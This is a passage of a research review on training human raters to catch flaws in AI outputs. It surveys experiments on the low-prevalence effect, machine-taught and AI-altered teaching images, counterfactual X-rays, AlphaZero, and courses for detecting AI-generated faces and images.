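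A screener who is told that a suspicious bag contains no planted threat may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all. Raters could make the same mistake about a suspicious output, so trainers should tell them only that nobody planted a flaw in it.

### When threats are rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport officers show the effect too. The earlier example of a rater with 50 flawed outputs among 1,000 didn't account for this effect, so a real rater would probably catch fewer.

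Detection also depends on how often each kind of target appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game called Airport Scanner and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. A rater who often sees ordinary errors could still miss a kind that appears once in several thousand outputs, and that kind may be the most dangerous.

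Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Researchers have slowed people down, split the display in two and shown people which parts they hadn't yet looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven remedies, and only one increased detection. That remedy interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

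Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a method that resembles threat image projection. They scattered extra trials, called "probes", through a search task, and these always contained a target. In most of the experiments, a red circle after each probe showed where the target was. The researchers measured the benefit only on the other trials.

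In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among 12 shapes. One trial in ten contained a T, and all the other shapes were L's. Each student did 250 ordinary trials alone and 250 with 50 extra trials added. Half of the extra trials contained a T, and they came either as probes scattered throughout or as a single burst in the middle. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

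The second experiment tested whether the benefit extended to targets unlike those in the probes. 160 students looked for either a T or an O among L's and Q's, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes showed each target. The table gives the average rise in hit rate for a target, divided by how much that rise varied between people.

| Share of probes that showed this target | Size of the benefit |
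|---|---|
| None | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw only T's in the probes got better at finding T's but not O's. If they had just become more careful overall, they would have improved at both.

The third experiment used eye-tracking to find out why. Thirty-two students searched larger displays, with one target in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The overall hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. On trials without a target, students looked at about as many shapes as before, roughly 17 of 24, but they looked first at those that resembled the more common probe. They less often missed a target because they had never looked at it, but they were no better at recognising a target once they were looking at it. McCarley's volunteers showed the opposite pattern after four sessions of practice, so training and probes may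 help with different parts of the task.

In the fourth experiment, 81 students did a similar task, and about half of them received no feedback on the probes. Hits on the commonly probed target rose from 70.5% to 78.9% across both groups, and the rise did not depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because students who received it found 75.1% of targets, while the others found 68.0%. But these figures include the trials without probes, on which nobody received feedback. The gap on those trials was not reliably smaller, so the two groups may have differed in ability from the start. Students who received feedback also seemed to improve a little on the less common target, but this result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

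These results are unlikely to carry over to AI outputs unchanged. A T is easy to tell from an L once a person looks straight at it, so false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′, a measure of sensitivity. They think probes increase sensitivity, but the older bursts of common targets raised false alarms as well as hits. Error-free AI outputs often look odd, so probes might make raters flag more of them. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

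The scattered probes were also frequent, raising the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas airports project threats onto only 1% to 4% of bags. A company with 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed, would have to plant about 267 more flawed outputs to reach 25%, and its raters would have to read them all. It would also need to plant every kind of flaw it cared about. Contrasting pairs could teach raters to recognise a flaw before they start work, and a few planted examples during the work might remind them to keep looking for it. No known experiment has combined the two.

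### What AI rating often lacks

Chick sexers and screeners work with fairly stable categories, because chick anatomy doesn't change from year to year and guns always need certain parts. But an AI model's typical errors may change with its next version, before a rater has spent anywhere near the 50 hours over which screeners improved most.

Chick sexers and baggage screeners can also get confirmed answers. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check. One hatchery paid them a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had reason to learn from the result. Screeners don't find out about the real bags they wrongly pass, but threat image projection gives them cases with known answers. Many raters get neither kind of feedback. If a rater approves a flawed legal summary, the error may never be discovered.

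People in these trades also get a lot of practice. A chick sexer handles about a million birds a year and does nearly the same task each time, while an AI rater may judge code and medical advice on the same day. The precedents therefore apply best to raters who do one kind of checking for a long time, on outputs that somebody can verify, such as programs with thorough tests.

### Training raters to share a standard

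A manager who rates an employee's work has no definitive answer to check the rating against. Personnel psychologists have addressed this since the 1980s with frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters to apply a common standard. Trainers define each aspect of performance, such as how well someone handles a complaint, and give examples of poor, average and excellent behaviour. The raters then score practice cases, often on video, and compare their scores with those agreed on by a panel of experts. The trainer explains the differences, and the raters try again.

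Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater Training Revisited*, pooled the experiments on this method. Training improved rating accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average, a useful gain but smaller than an earlier review had found. Accuracy was measured as closeness to experts' scores, so if the experts overlook something, training will teach raters to overlook it too, and measured accuracy will still rise.

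Experts can miss subtle flaws too, so those who set the standard would need more time and better tools than the raters, and would need to record where they still disagreed. Training with contrasting examples could then help with judgements that are too fine for the labels "sound" and "flawed", such as how far a safety experiment supports its conclusion. Instead of one pair of examples, raters might study five versions of the same report, each claiming slightly more than the evidence allows, and learn at what point the experts would stop trusting it.

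## Experiments in which algorithms choose or alter teaching images

In most of the experiments so far, researchers, teachers or trainers chose the examples. In machine teaching, an algorithm chooses examples that lead a learner to a known target, such as telling four species of moth apart. An AI system that selects or makes contrasting pairs for raters would be doing machine teaching. Most tests on people have used images, because researchers have large collections of labeled images and can alter an image a little at a time.

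### Two parcels and a weight limit

Suppose a courier accepts parcels only up to a secret weight limit between 0 and 1 kg. A learner wants to narrow the limit down to a range 0.01 kg wide.

The learner could watch customers hand over parcels of random weights. After *n* parcels, the heaviest accepted one will on average be about 1/*n* kg below the limit, and the lightest refused one about 1/*n* kg above it. This narrows the limit to a range about 2/*n* kg wide, so the learner needs to see about 200 parcels.

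A learner who can choose the parcels needs far fewer. The first should weigh 0.5 kg, and each later one should be in the middle of the remaining range. Every answer halves the range, so after seven parcels it is 1/128 kg wide, which is less than 0.01 kg.

A teacher who knows that the limit is 0.637 kg needs only two parcels, a contrasting pair in which the one weighing 0.632 kg is accepted and the one weighing 0.642 kg is refused. To narrow the limit to a range of 0.0001 kg, a learner would need about 20,000 random parcels or 14 well-chosen questions, but the teacher would still need only two parcels.

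The teacher's advantage depends on knowing both the courier's weight limit and how the learner learns. A teacher who is wrong about the limit will mislead the learner just as quickly. Two parcels are enough for someone who remembers both and believes that only weight matters, but someone who suspects that the courier also considers size may wonder whether the second parcel was in a bigger box. Both kinds of knowledge are uncertain with AI outputs, because the generator may misidentify which output in a pair is sound and may predict poorly what raters will notice.

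Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, studied a learner that asks about an example and a teacher that gives the answer and adds a second example for contrast. They proved that if the teacher makes the best possible choices from all the examples, the learner and teacher together never need more than twice as many examples as the teacher would need alone.

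Wang and colleagues then restricted the teacher to examples that resembled the learner's but had the opposite label, or that looked very different but had the same label. They simulated learners sorting butterflies from moths and wasps from weevils, with a teacher that always picked the permitted example that would rule out the most wrong answers. The teacher helped when it had a wider choice of examples. When it could use only the closest or most distant ones, learners usually needed more questions and examples in total than if they had worked alone. The researchers explain that such examples mostly repeated what the learner's question had already revealed.

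This result may not count against using near misses, which differ in only one respect, to teach people. The simulated learners noticed every feature and forgot nothing, so a near-duplicate had little to teach them. A person who can't yet see what separates two programs may need one. The simulation is still a reason not to choose pairs by closeness alone, because even a perfectly matched pair is wasted on raters who already catch the flaw it shows.

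### Choosing images for learners who guess and forget

People don't discard every idea that an example contradicts. STRICT, a method that Singla and colleagues published in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014), allows for this. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, describe how it works. It assumes that a learner holds one rule at a time, such as "the moth with darker wings is species A". The learner keeps the rule if it gives the right answer for the next image, and otherwise switches to another at random. Rules with more weight are more likely to be the next choice, and a rule loses weight each time it gives a wrong answer:

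new weight = old weight × 1 / (1 + e^(α*m*))

*m* is the rule's confidence in its wrong answer, and α is how consistently the learner acts on a rule. With α at 0.5, a rule with high confidence (*m* = 4) keeps 12% of its weight after a mistake, and one with low confidence (*m* = 0.2) keeps 48%. If α were infinite, one mistake would eliminate a rule, as in the parcel example. The program builds a lesson by repeatedly adding the image that would most reduce the learner's expected errors. It does this in advance, so everyone gets the same lesson.

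Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, adapted the lesson to each learner. Their program used each answer to estimate how the person would label similar images. It then chose the image that, if the person labelled it correctly, would most reduce the predicted errors on the rest. People recruited online studied 9 to 15 images of Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed life or leaves, then labelled new images without feedback. Each combination of teaching method and image type had 25 to 35 participants.

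| How the program chose the images | Average test score |
|---|---|
| To reduce this learner's predicted errors | 73% |
| At random | 67% |
| The image this learner was probably most wrong about | 66% |
| To reduce predicted errors, assuming every answer was correct | 64% |
| The most typical images of each category | 58% |

The fourth method was the same as the first except that it ignored people's answers, and it did no better than choosing at random. Most of the first method's benefit therefore seems to have come from responding to mistakes. People who saw only the most typical images did well during the lesson but worst on the test, because they kept practising on the same few images. The image a learner was most wrong about tended to be an oddity that taught little about the rest of the category.

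The adaptive method did not beat random choice on the leaves. Each leaf category was a genus containing several species, and learners tended to assume that all its members looked like the one they had noticed. A course that adapts to each rater would still have to show that one kind of flaw, such as averaging too early, can take several forms.

Mac Aodha and colleagues kept a fixed lesson but added explanations. In their method, EXPLAIN, a neural network trained on the same categories highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced its answer, such as the white spots on a butterfly's wing. EXPLAIN favoured typical images with compact highlights, partly because STRICT tended to pick unusual ones. About 40 people per group studied 20 images and then took a test on 20 others.

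| Average test score | Random images | Random images with highlights | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Three conditions in eye scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |
| The same characters, using people's judgements of similarity | – | – | 53.1% | 65.4% |

Highlights on random images raised scores by more than 11 points for both the eye scans and the characters. Having the algorithm choose the images as well helped with the eye scans but made results worse for the characters. The fourth image in the algorithm's character lesson showed the same character as the third in very different handwriting, and most learners got it wrong. They later did worse at recognising that character. Everyone had the same lesson, so one badly chosen image affected the whole group,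 whereas random lessons differed from person to person.

The researchers suspected that the network's measure of similarity between characters did not match people's judgments. They asked 51 online workers to group the characters by appearance, built a new measure of similarity from the results, and judged by hand which highlights were clear. With these changes, EXPLAIN's score rose by 19 points. A language model that generates lessons for raters could similarly treat two flaws as alike when people see no connection between them. Asking some raters to sort examples beforehand would be a cheap way to check for this.

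### Highlighting what separates two birds

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for an image to belong to another category. A highlight can show what matters in one image without showing how it differs from the alternative. If two species both have a slender neck, for example, highlighting the neck doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues explained the classifications of a network that could identify birds. Given photographs of two species, a program tried replacing the network's representation of each region in the first photograph with its representation of each region in the second. The program then marked the pair of regions for which this replacement most changed the network's classification. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, it marked the beaks.

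The researchers used these marks to teach 26 machine learning graduate students to identify birds. Each short session covered two species, with nine birds for training and five for the test. During training, the students could compare each bird with an example of each species, and they saw feedback when they made a mistake. In the test, they saw one bird at a time, without examples or marks.

| Feedback after a mistake | Average test score |
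|---|---|
| The regions that separate the two species | 78.8% |
| The region that most influenced the network's answer | 74.3% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.1% |

The test is relevant to raters because people trained by comparison and then judged single items. But the difference between the first and last rows reached only the 87% confidence level, short of the usual 95%, and the difference between the first and second rows reached only 51%. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning showed a similar pattern, scoring 72.4% with counterfactual feedback and 61.7% without explanations. Both results favour counterfactual feedback but are too uncertain to show that it works better than ordinary highlighting.

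A later experiment found a much larger difference. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, had people learn to distinguish the hooded warbler from the Kentucky warbler, which people can't tell apart by colour alone. Learners studied ten pairs of photographs. For one group, the program darkened everything except the regions it identified as typical of one species and not the other. On a test where guessing would score 50%, this group scored 95%, compared with 77% for people who saw the whole photographs and 60% for people who saw regions chosen at random.

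The 18-point gap between useful regions and whole photographs suggests that pointing to the difference can help a lot, but the test covered only one pair of species, and the method may have suited those birds unusually well. The 60% score with random regions suggests that a wrong highlight is worse than none, since those regions may have hidden the features people needed. If a generator marks the wrong line of a flawed program, raters may do worse than if they had read the whole program unaided.

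### L-WISE: easier images first, with the differences exaggerated

The methods described so far chose or marked existing images. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) also changed the images themselves. They made the features of each category more obvious at the start of training, then gradually removed the changes.

The researchers first needed to know which images people would find difficult. They used a neural network trained on images altered to make it misclassify them, because networks trained this way tend to rely on features that people also see. For each category, the network produces a number called a logit, which is higher when the image looks more like a member of that category. The researchers scored each image's difficulty by its logit for the correct category, with a higher logit meaning an easier image.

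To check the score, the researchers showed people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Given one photograph that someone identified correctly and one that someone got wrong, the score would rank the first as easier about 72% of the time. It predicted people's errors better than earlier methods did, and much better than the logits of a network without the special training.

The same number can guide changes to an image. A program works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the correct logit, makes them, and repeats the process. In the teaching experiments, it looked for the change that maximised this quantity:

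logit of the correct category − average logit of the other categories

A limit on the total change, called the pixel budget, kept each altered image close to the original. One species of moth, for example, was given larger wing spots. In the animal test, these changes raised people's accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Standard tools that adjust light and contrast changed the images more but did not significantly affect accuracy.

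Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to recognise four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of growth in the colon. Training consisted of eight blocks of 16 images, and learners found out the correct answer after each one. Two schedules controlled what they saw:

| Training block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images drawn from the easiest | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
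| Pixel budget | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

By the seventh block, learners were seeing ordinary images of any difficulty. A control group saw random, unaltered images throughout, with the same number of trials and feedback. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, with about 30 in most groups and about 60 in some of the control groups. For the moths and skin lesions, they replaced the real names with names from Greek mythology so that nobody could guess from the name. Everyone then took a test on 40 new, unaltered images without feedback.

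| Task | Chance | Control group | L-WISE group | Gain in the margin above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% | 58% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 72% |
| Colon growths | 50% | about 64% | about 68% | 33% |

The last column can make the gains look larger than they are. With skin lesions, the L-WISE group scored 22 points above chance and the control group 13, a relative gain of roughly 70%, but the L-WISE group still got more than half of the lesions wrong. L-WISE learners finished the same number of training trials 20% to 23% faster than the control group.

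For the colon growths, the control group correctly labelled 66% of the "malignant" ones (the researchers' word for growths that are in fact pre-cancerous) and wrongly gave that label to 39% of the benign ones. The L-WISE group's rates were 70% and 34%. Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.69 for the control group and 0.94 for the L-WISE group, while the criterion (c) is close to −0.06 for both, so a greater readiness to call growths malignant doesn't explain the improvement.

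### Which parts of L-WISE helped

Talbot and colleagues repeated the moth and skin tasks with parts of the method removed. In the "shuffled" versions, people saw the same mixture of altered or easier images, but not in order from easy to hard.

| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 38% |
| Altered images, changes shrinking over time | 58% | 45% |
| Altered images, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
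| Easier images, becoming harder over time | 49% | 44% |
| Easier images, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE (both, in order) | 60% | 47% |

When images were altered, people learned more if the exaggeration faded during training than if strongly altered images could appear late. In the moth task, which used a selection of easier images, people did significantly better when the images were shuffled than when they progressed from easy to hard. The benefit in that task came from seeing easier images on average.

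The full method was not significantly more accurate than using altered images in order or easier images in shuffled order, although it was faster than both. A team training raters might therefore get most of the benefit by selecting clear examples, which is simpler than altering them and can't introduce new errors.

Too much exaggeration can stop people from learning the real features. In an early pilot with skin lesions, the pixel budget started at 20 instead of 8. The group that saw altered images did not do significantly better on the test than the control group, and its accuracy fell suddenly when the alterations stopped. The researchers suspect that people had learned to look for exaggerated features and could not find the subtler ones in real lesions.

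Alteration can also remove natural variety. Strong alteration tended to turn pictures of benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma clearer but hides how much real moles vary. In one photograph of an antelope, the program produced what looked like a second antelope. The skin images came mostly from people with pale skin, so making lesions more typical of that collection could teach people to miss melanoma on darker skin. Talbot and colleagues say that researchers must investigate such biases before anyone uses the method in medical education.

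In L-WISE, people learned from images that an AI had altered, and the skill transferred to natural images of the same categories. These findings support part of the argument for training raters on AI-generated examples. But the learners saw images one at a time rather than in pairs, and the alterations made each image a clearer member of its own category. A generator of contrasting pairs has the harder task of moving an example into the other category while changing as little else as possible.

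Course designers could borrow the idea of fading exaggeration. In the report on two garages, 40 of Garage B's 200 vans broke down. An early lesson could reduce the 200 to 50, so that 80% broke down and the claim that Garage B's vans are more reliable looks absurd. Later lessons could bring the two garages' rates closer together until the same faulty reasoning no longer produces an absurd conclusion. Whether this would work with text is unknown. The pilot suggests that the course should spend plenty of time on the realistic versions, or raters may learn to notice only absurd conclusions.

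### Altered X-rays for medical students

A closer parallel to contrasting pairs is a medical image altered to show a different diagnosis. An AI can take a real chest X-ray of someone with pneumonia and generate an image of how the same chest might look if healthy. The ribs and heart stay roughly the same, so the learner can concentrate on what the disease changes.

Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, tried such images with 26 medical students and 16 doctors. The X-rays showed healthy lungs, pneumonia or pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs). Participants answered by moving a slider between two options. Accuracy was measured by how close they moved it to the correct end, so 50% means no better than chance.

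The study began with a test of diagnosis, and participants' accuracy was 61.9% on the first 18 images. They then learned that the next 18 would include AI-generated images. Their accuracy on these was 1.1% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training task had not yet begun, so this small change isn't evidence against training with counterfactual images.

In that task, participants saw a real X-ray and two altered versions of it, each showing one of the other two conditions. They had to decide which version showed a named condition, such as pneumonia. Over 18 trials, accuracy averaged 67.0%, and it was 6.8% higher in the second half than in the first, a statistically significant difference. Some of this improvement may be learning, but participants may also have been getting used to the task or to the look of the generated images, and no comparison group practised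 with ordinary X-rays. Participants didn't diagnose a new set of real X-rays afterwards, so the study can't show whether the exercise made them better at diagnosis. Mohr and colleagues suggest adding feedback that explains each mistake.

The generated images were imperfect. In the first test, participants diagnosed real X-rays more accurately than generated ones. In another part of the study, they saw a real X-ray beside an altered version and picked out the real one 67.4% of the time. If a course always paired a real healthy X-ray with an altered diseased one, learners could identify the diseased one by spotting traces of the alteration. Mohr and colleagues avoided this in their training task by altering both options. With text, it would likewise make sense to have the generator rewrite both the sound and the flawed half of each pair.

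A better trial would randomly assign students to practise with altered pairs, pairs of real X-rays from different patients, or single X-rays, with the same feedback and practice time for all. The students would then diagnose new, real X-rays one at a time, immediately and some weeks later. If those who practised with altered pairs did best, the benefit would probably come from keeping the patient the same.

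### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

In all these experiments, people already knew the right answers, and the learners were mostly beginners. Raters may have to oversee models that know more than any available expert. Chess provides a small test of whether experts can learn from such a system. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

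In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that people had not yet discovered. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated its preferred lines of play from weaker ones. They kept the patterns that were unusual in human games and that another neural network could learn from examples, then picked positions that illustrated each one well.

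Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

Only four grandmasters took part, and there was no comparison group who practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so the improvement could partly reflect practice or easier positions in the last round. The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so it measured how well the grandmasters learned to agree with the program. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's results show that its judgement is usually better than theirs, but raters can't assume the same of a model they are supposed to check.

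## Experiments in training people to recognise AI-generated images and text

In some experiments, people learn from AI outputs by judging whether a face, photograph or passage of text came from an AI or a person. Raters need a different skill, because they already know that an AI produced the output and have to decide whether it is faulty. If an AI wrote two programs for averaging school test scores and one gave the wrong averages, recognising an AI's style would not help a rater find the faulty program.

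The trials still bear on the proposal because they test whether adults can learn subtle distinctions in AI outputs from a short course. Unlike people who train raters, the researchers can be certain of their labels because they know where every example came from. In these trials, a hit means correctly identifying an AI-generated item, and a false alarm means calling a real item AI-generated.

### Reading the signs backwards

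Untrained people often do worse than chance at identifying AI-generated faces, because they judge them to be human more often than they do real faces. Psychologists call this AI hyperrealism. A 2023 study by Miller and colleagues, described in the University of Southampton's plan for a training project, helps to explain it. People listed the features they had used to judge faces, such as how well proportioned a face was. A computer model using those features classified 94% of the faces correctly, while the people did badly. They noticed the useful features but misinterpreted them, for instance by thinking that a well-proportioned face was probably human when it was more likely to be AI-generated.

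AI models learn to make faces from huge numbers of photographs. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that the resulting faces are more average than real ones, and that super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, were better than others at telling the two apart.

Someone who scores below chance has useful information but draws the wrong conclusion from it, so correcting one belief can improve their score a lot. A rater who misses a subtle flaw may have noticed nothing. Large improvements with faces are therefore weak evidence that training would produce similar ones with flawed code or arguments.

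### Learning from overall impressions

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught 45 people to attend to overall qualities of a face instead of looking for small errors. Participants rated about 100 faces on how distinctive, memorable, proportional, symmetrical, attractive and expressive they were. The researchers told them which faces were AI-generated but left them to work out for themselves that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

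The tests before and after training used new faces. In one test, participants saw two human faces and one AI face and had to pick the AI one. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. Their confidence became a good guide to their accuracy only after training. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice with the test as the explanation, and a Canadian laboratory obtained equally strong results. The training also worked online.

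When participants pick the AI-generated face from a set of three, their general tendency to answer "real" or "AI-generated" does not affect the score. But the set gives them two real faces for comparison, which someone looking at a single online profile does not have. The control study also does not show which part of the training mattered. People might have learned as much from seeing 100 labelled faces without rating them.

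The DISCERN-AI programme teaches similar cues explicitly. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), it takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts. The first corrects beliefs that are the reverse of the truth, such as that a memorable face is probably AI-generated. The second covers useful signs that people overlook, such as a highly polished image. The third trains them to ignore signs that don't help, including smooth skin and smiling.

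The original plan drew on Kornell and Bjork's experiments with paintings. Learners would see real and AI faces interleaved, guess which was which and then find out the answer. Each block would focus on one feature and use faces that showed it strongly.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on the programme, with a total of 661 participants. People scored below chance without the training and above chance after it. Two of the experiments used a shortened version, and people still scored above chance when retested 20 days later. Hits rose and false alarms fell, so the training did more than make people readier to call any face AI-generated. People can evidently learn these cues from stated rules or labelled examples, but neither team compared the two methods.

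### Five minutes on rendering errors

Other courses teach people to look for artefacts, the local errors that an image model leaves behind. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a five-minute course of this kind in experiments with 664 participants, 283 of them super-recognisers. The course showed six AI faces and pointed out what was wrong with each, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten faces with feedback and saw the six examples again.

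In the first experiment, participants judged new faces one at a time. The table compares the hits, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) of trained and untrained people.

| Group | Hits | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ability, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Typical ability, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

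With training, people of typical ability correctly identified 20 percentage points more of the AI faces, but their d′ rose only to about zero, which is chance. They were then about as likely to call a real face AI-generated as an AI face. The training removed their tendency to judge AI faces more human than real ones, but only super-recognisers learned to tell the two apart.

In a second experiment, participants saw a real and an AI-generated face side by side and chose which was AI-generated. Typical participants scored 42% without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers scored 54% and 64%. Even with a real face for comparison, trained typical participants did no better than guessing.

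Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately, so differences between the groups could account for part of the effect. Trained people also took longer. In the first experiment, those of typical ability spent about 3.0 seconds on each face, compared with 1.6 seconds for untrained people recruited in the same way. Some of the benefit may have come from looking more carefully, which a simple instruction could also encourage.

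Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, randomly assigned 184 people to either a lesson on artefacts or a coffee break halfway through a test. The lesson raised the share of synthetic faces correctly identified from 57% to 79%, but accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%, so total accuracy rose by less than four percentage points. Neither figure changed much in the coffee-break group.

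Based on these averages, d′ rose from about 0.94 to 1.15, while c fell from 0.30 to −0.24. The lesson made people slightly better at telling the faces apart and much readier to call any face AI-generated. Some of its advice may have made them suspicious of ordinary human faces. It presented a lopsided face as a possible sign of AI, although AI faces tend to be more symmetrical than real ones, and it warned about unnaturally smooth skin, which DISCERN-AI tells people to ignore. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not test each piece of advice separately.

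### Which lesson will last

Dawel and colleagues obtained far better results by teaching people to use overall impressions than Gray and colleagues did by teaching them to look for artefacts. Both studies used faces from the AI model StyleGAN3, but Dawel's training took about an hour and Gray's took five minutes, and the tests also differed. A fair comparison would use the same training time, number of examples and test for both methods.

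The two kinds of cue may also work together. The artefact lesson helped super-recognisers about as much as it helped other people. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that super-recognisers had been relying on cues other than artefacts, so the lesson added to what they already knew.

Artefacts are the less durable cue. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that a software update, or even a different prompt, can make them disappear. Dawel adds in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that fraudsters can discard any picture with an obvious error. Gray and colleagues describe a similar problem with passport photographs that blend two people's faces. Training helped people detect the blends when the images had blurred hair and jawlines, but not in a study where researchers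 removed these traces and taught people to look for subtler ones.

Averageness may last longer as a cue because it results from how the models learn. But nobody has shown that people trained on one model's faces can use this cue to recognise another's, and Dawel and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may change. A developer could presumably train a model to make more distinctive faces.

Learning about artefacts may help raters more than learning about averageness, because it is closer to learning to find faults. A misplaced tooth is an error, but an average face has nothing wrong with it, so learning about averageness is closer to learning a style. The equivalent in text would be learning that AI prose is smooth and tidy, which is equally true of sound and flawed answers.

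Losing an old cue also matters less for spotting errors than for spotting fakes. A fraud investigator loses a clue when an image model stops drawing misplaced teeth, but the model's images are still fake. A rater checking code doesn't need to catch an error that the model has stopped making, so only new kinds of error are a problem.

### Intelligence analysts and two kinds of mistake

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 US government analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes showing them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The examples covered impossible anatomy, overly polished styling, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The real images had flaws from cameras or file compression, to teach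 the analysts that an odd detail doesn't prove an image is AI-generated.

The analysts judged 40 images before the talk and 40 afterwards, making 2,544 judgements in total. Half saw image set A first, and the others saw set B first. The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 points from a baseline of 72%. It attributes most of this to a 14.2-point gain on real images (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 27.7). The 4-point gain on AI images was not statistically significant.

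On these figures, the main benefit was fewer false alarms. But the figures measure how much more one half of the analysts improved than the other, and both halves had the training. The accuracy of each half, which follows from the paper's regression results, gives a different picture:

| Images | Set A, then set B | Set B, then set A | Difference between the two changes | Average of the two changes |
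|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% to 73% | 68% to 78% | 9 points | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% to 63% | 61% to 71% | 14 points | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% to 84% | 77% to 87% | 4 points | 8 points |

Set A seems to have been easier, because analysts who moved on to it improved a lot, while those who moved on to set B barely improved. Subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels the effect of training and leaves twice the difference in difficulty. Averaging the two changes cancels that difference and leaves an improvement of about 5.5 points, which was larger on AI images than on real ones.

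Kamali and colleagues' own signal detection analysis, which averages the two halves, fits this reading. Sensitivity (d′) rose by a statistically significant 0.36. The analysts also became slightly more willing to call images AI-generated, though that change could be due to chance. They probably got better at telling the images apart, but by less than the headline figure, and mostly by correctly identifying more of the AI-generated images. The study had no untrained group, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

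The difference matters in practice. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 images, of which 50 are AI-generated. An 8-point rise in the hit rate would catch four more of them. A 3-point fall in the false-alarm rate would mean about 30 fewer real images wrongly flagged, while a 14.2-point fall would mean about 135 fewer. A single figure for overall accuracy cannot distinguish these outcomes, and a team that planned for the wrong one would badly misjudge how many flags it had to check.

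A larger trial shows that people can catch more AI images after training because they have become more willing to call any image AI-generated, which the detection rate alone does not reveal. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson. The best lesson used five images with explanations of their errors, such as a saucer floating below a cup. People who took it identified 74% of AI images, compared with 61% for people given no lesson.

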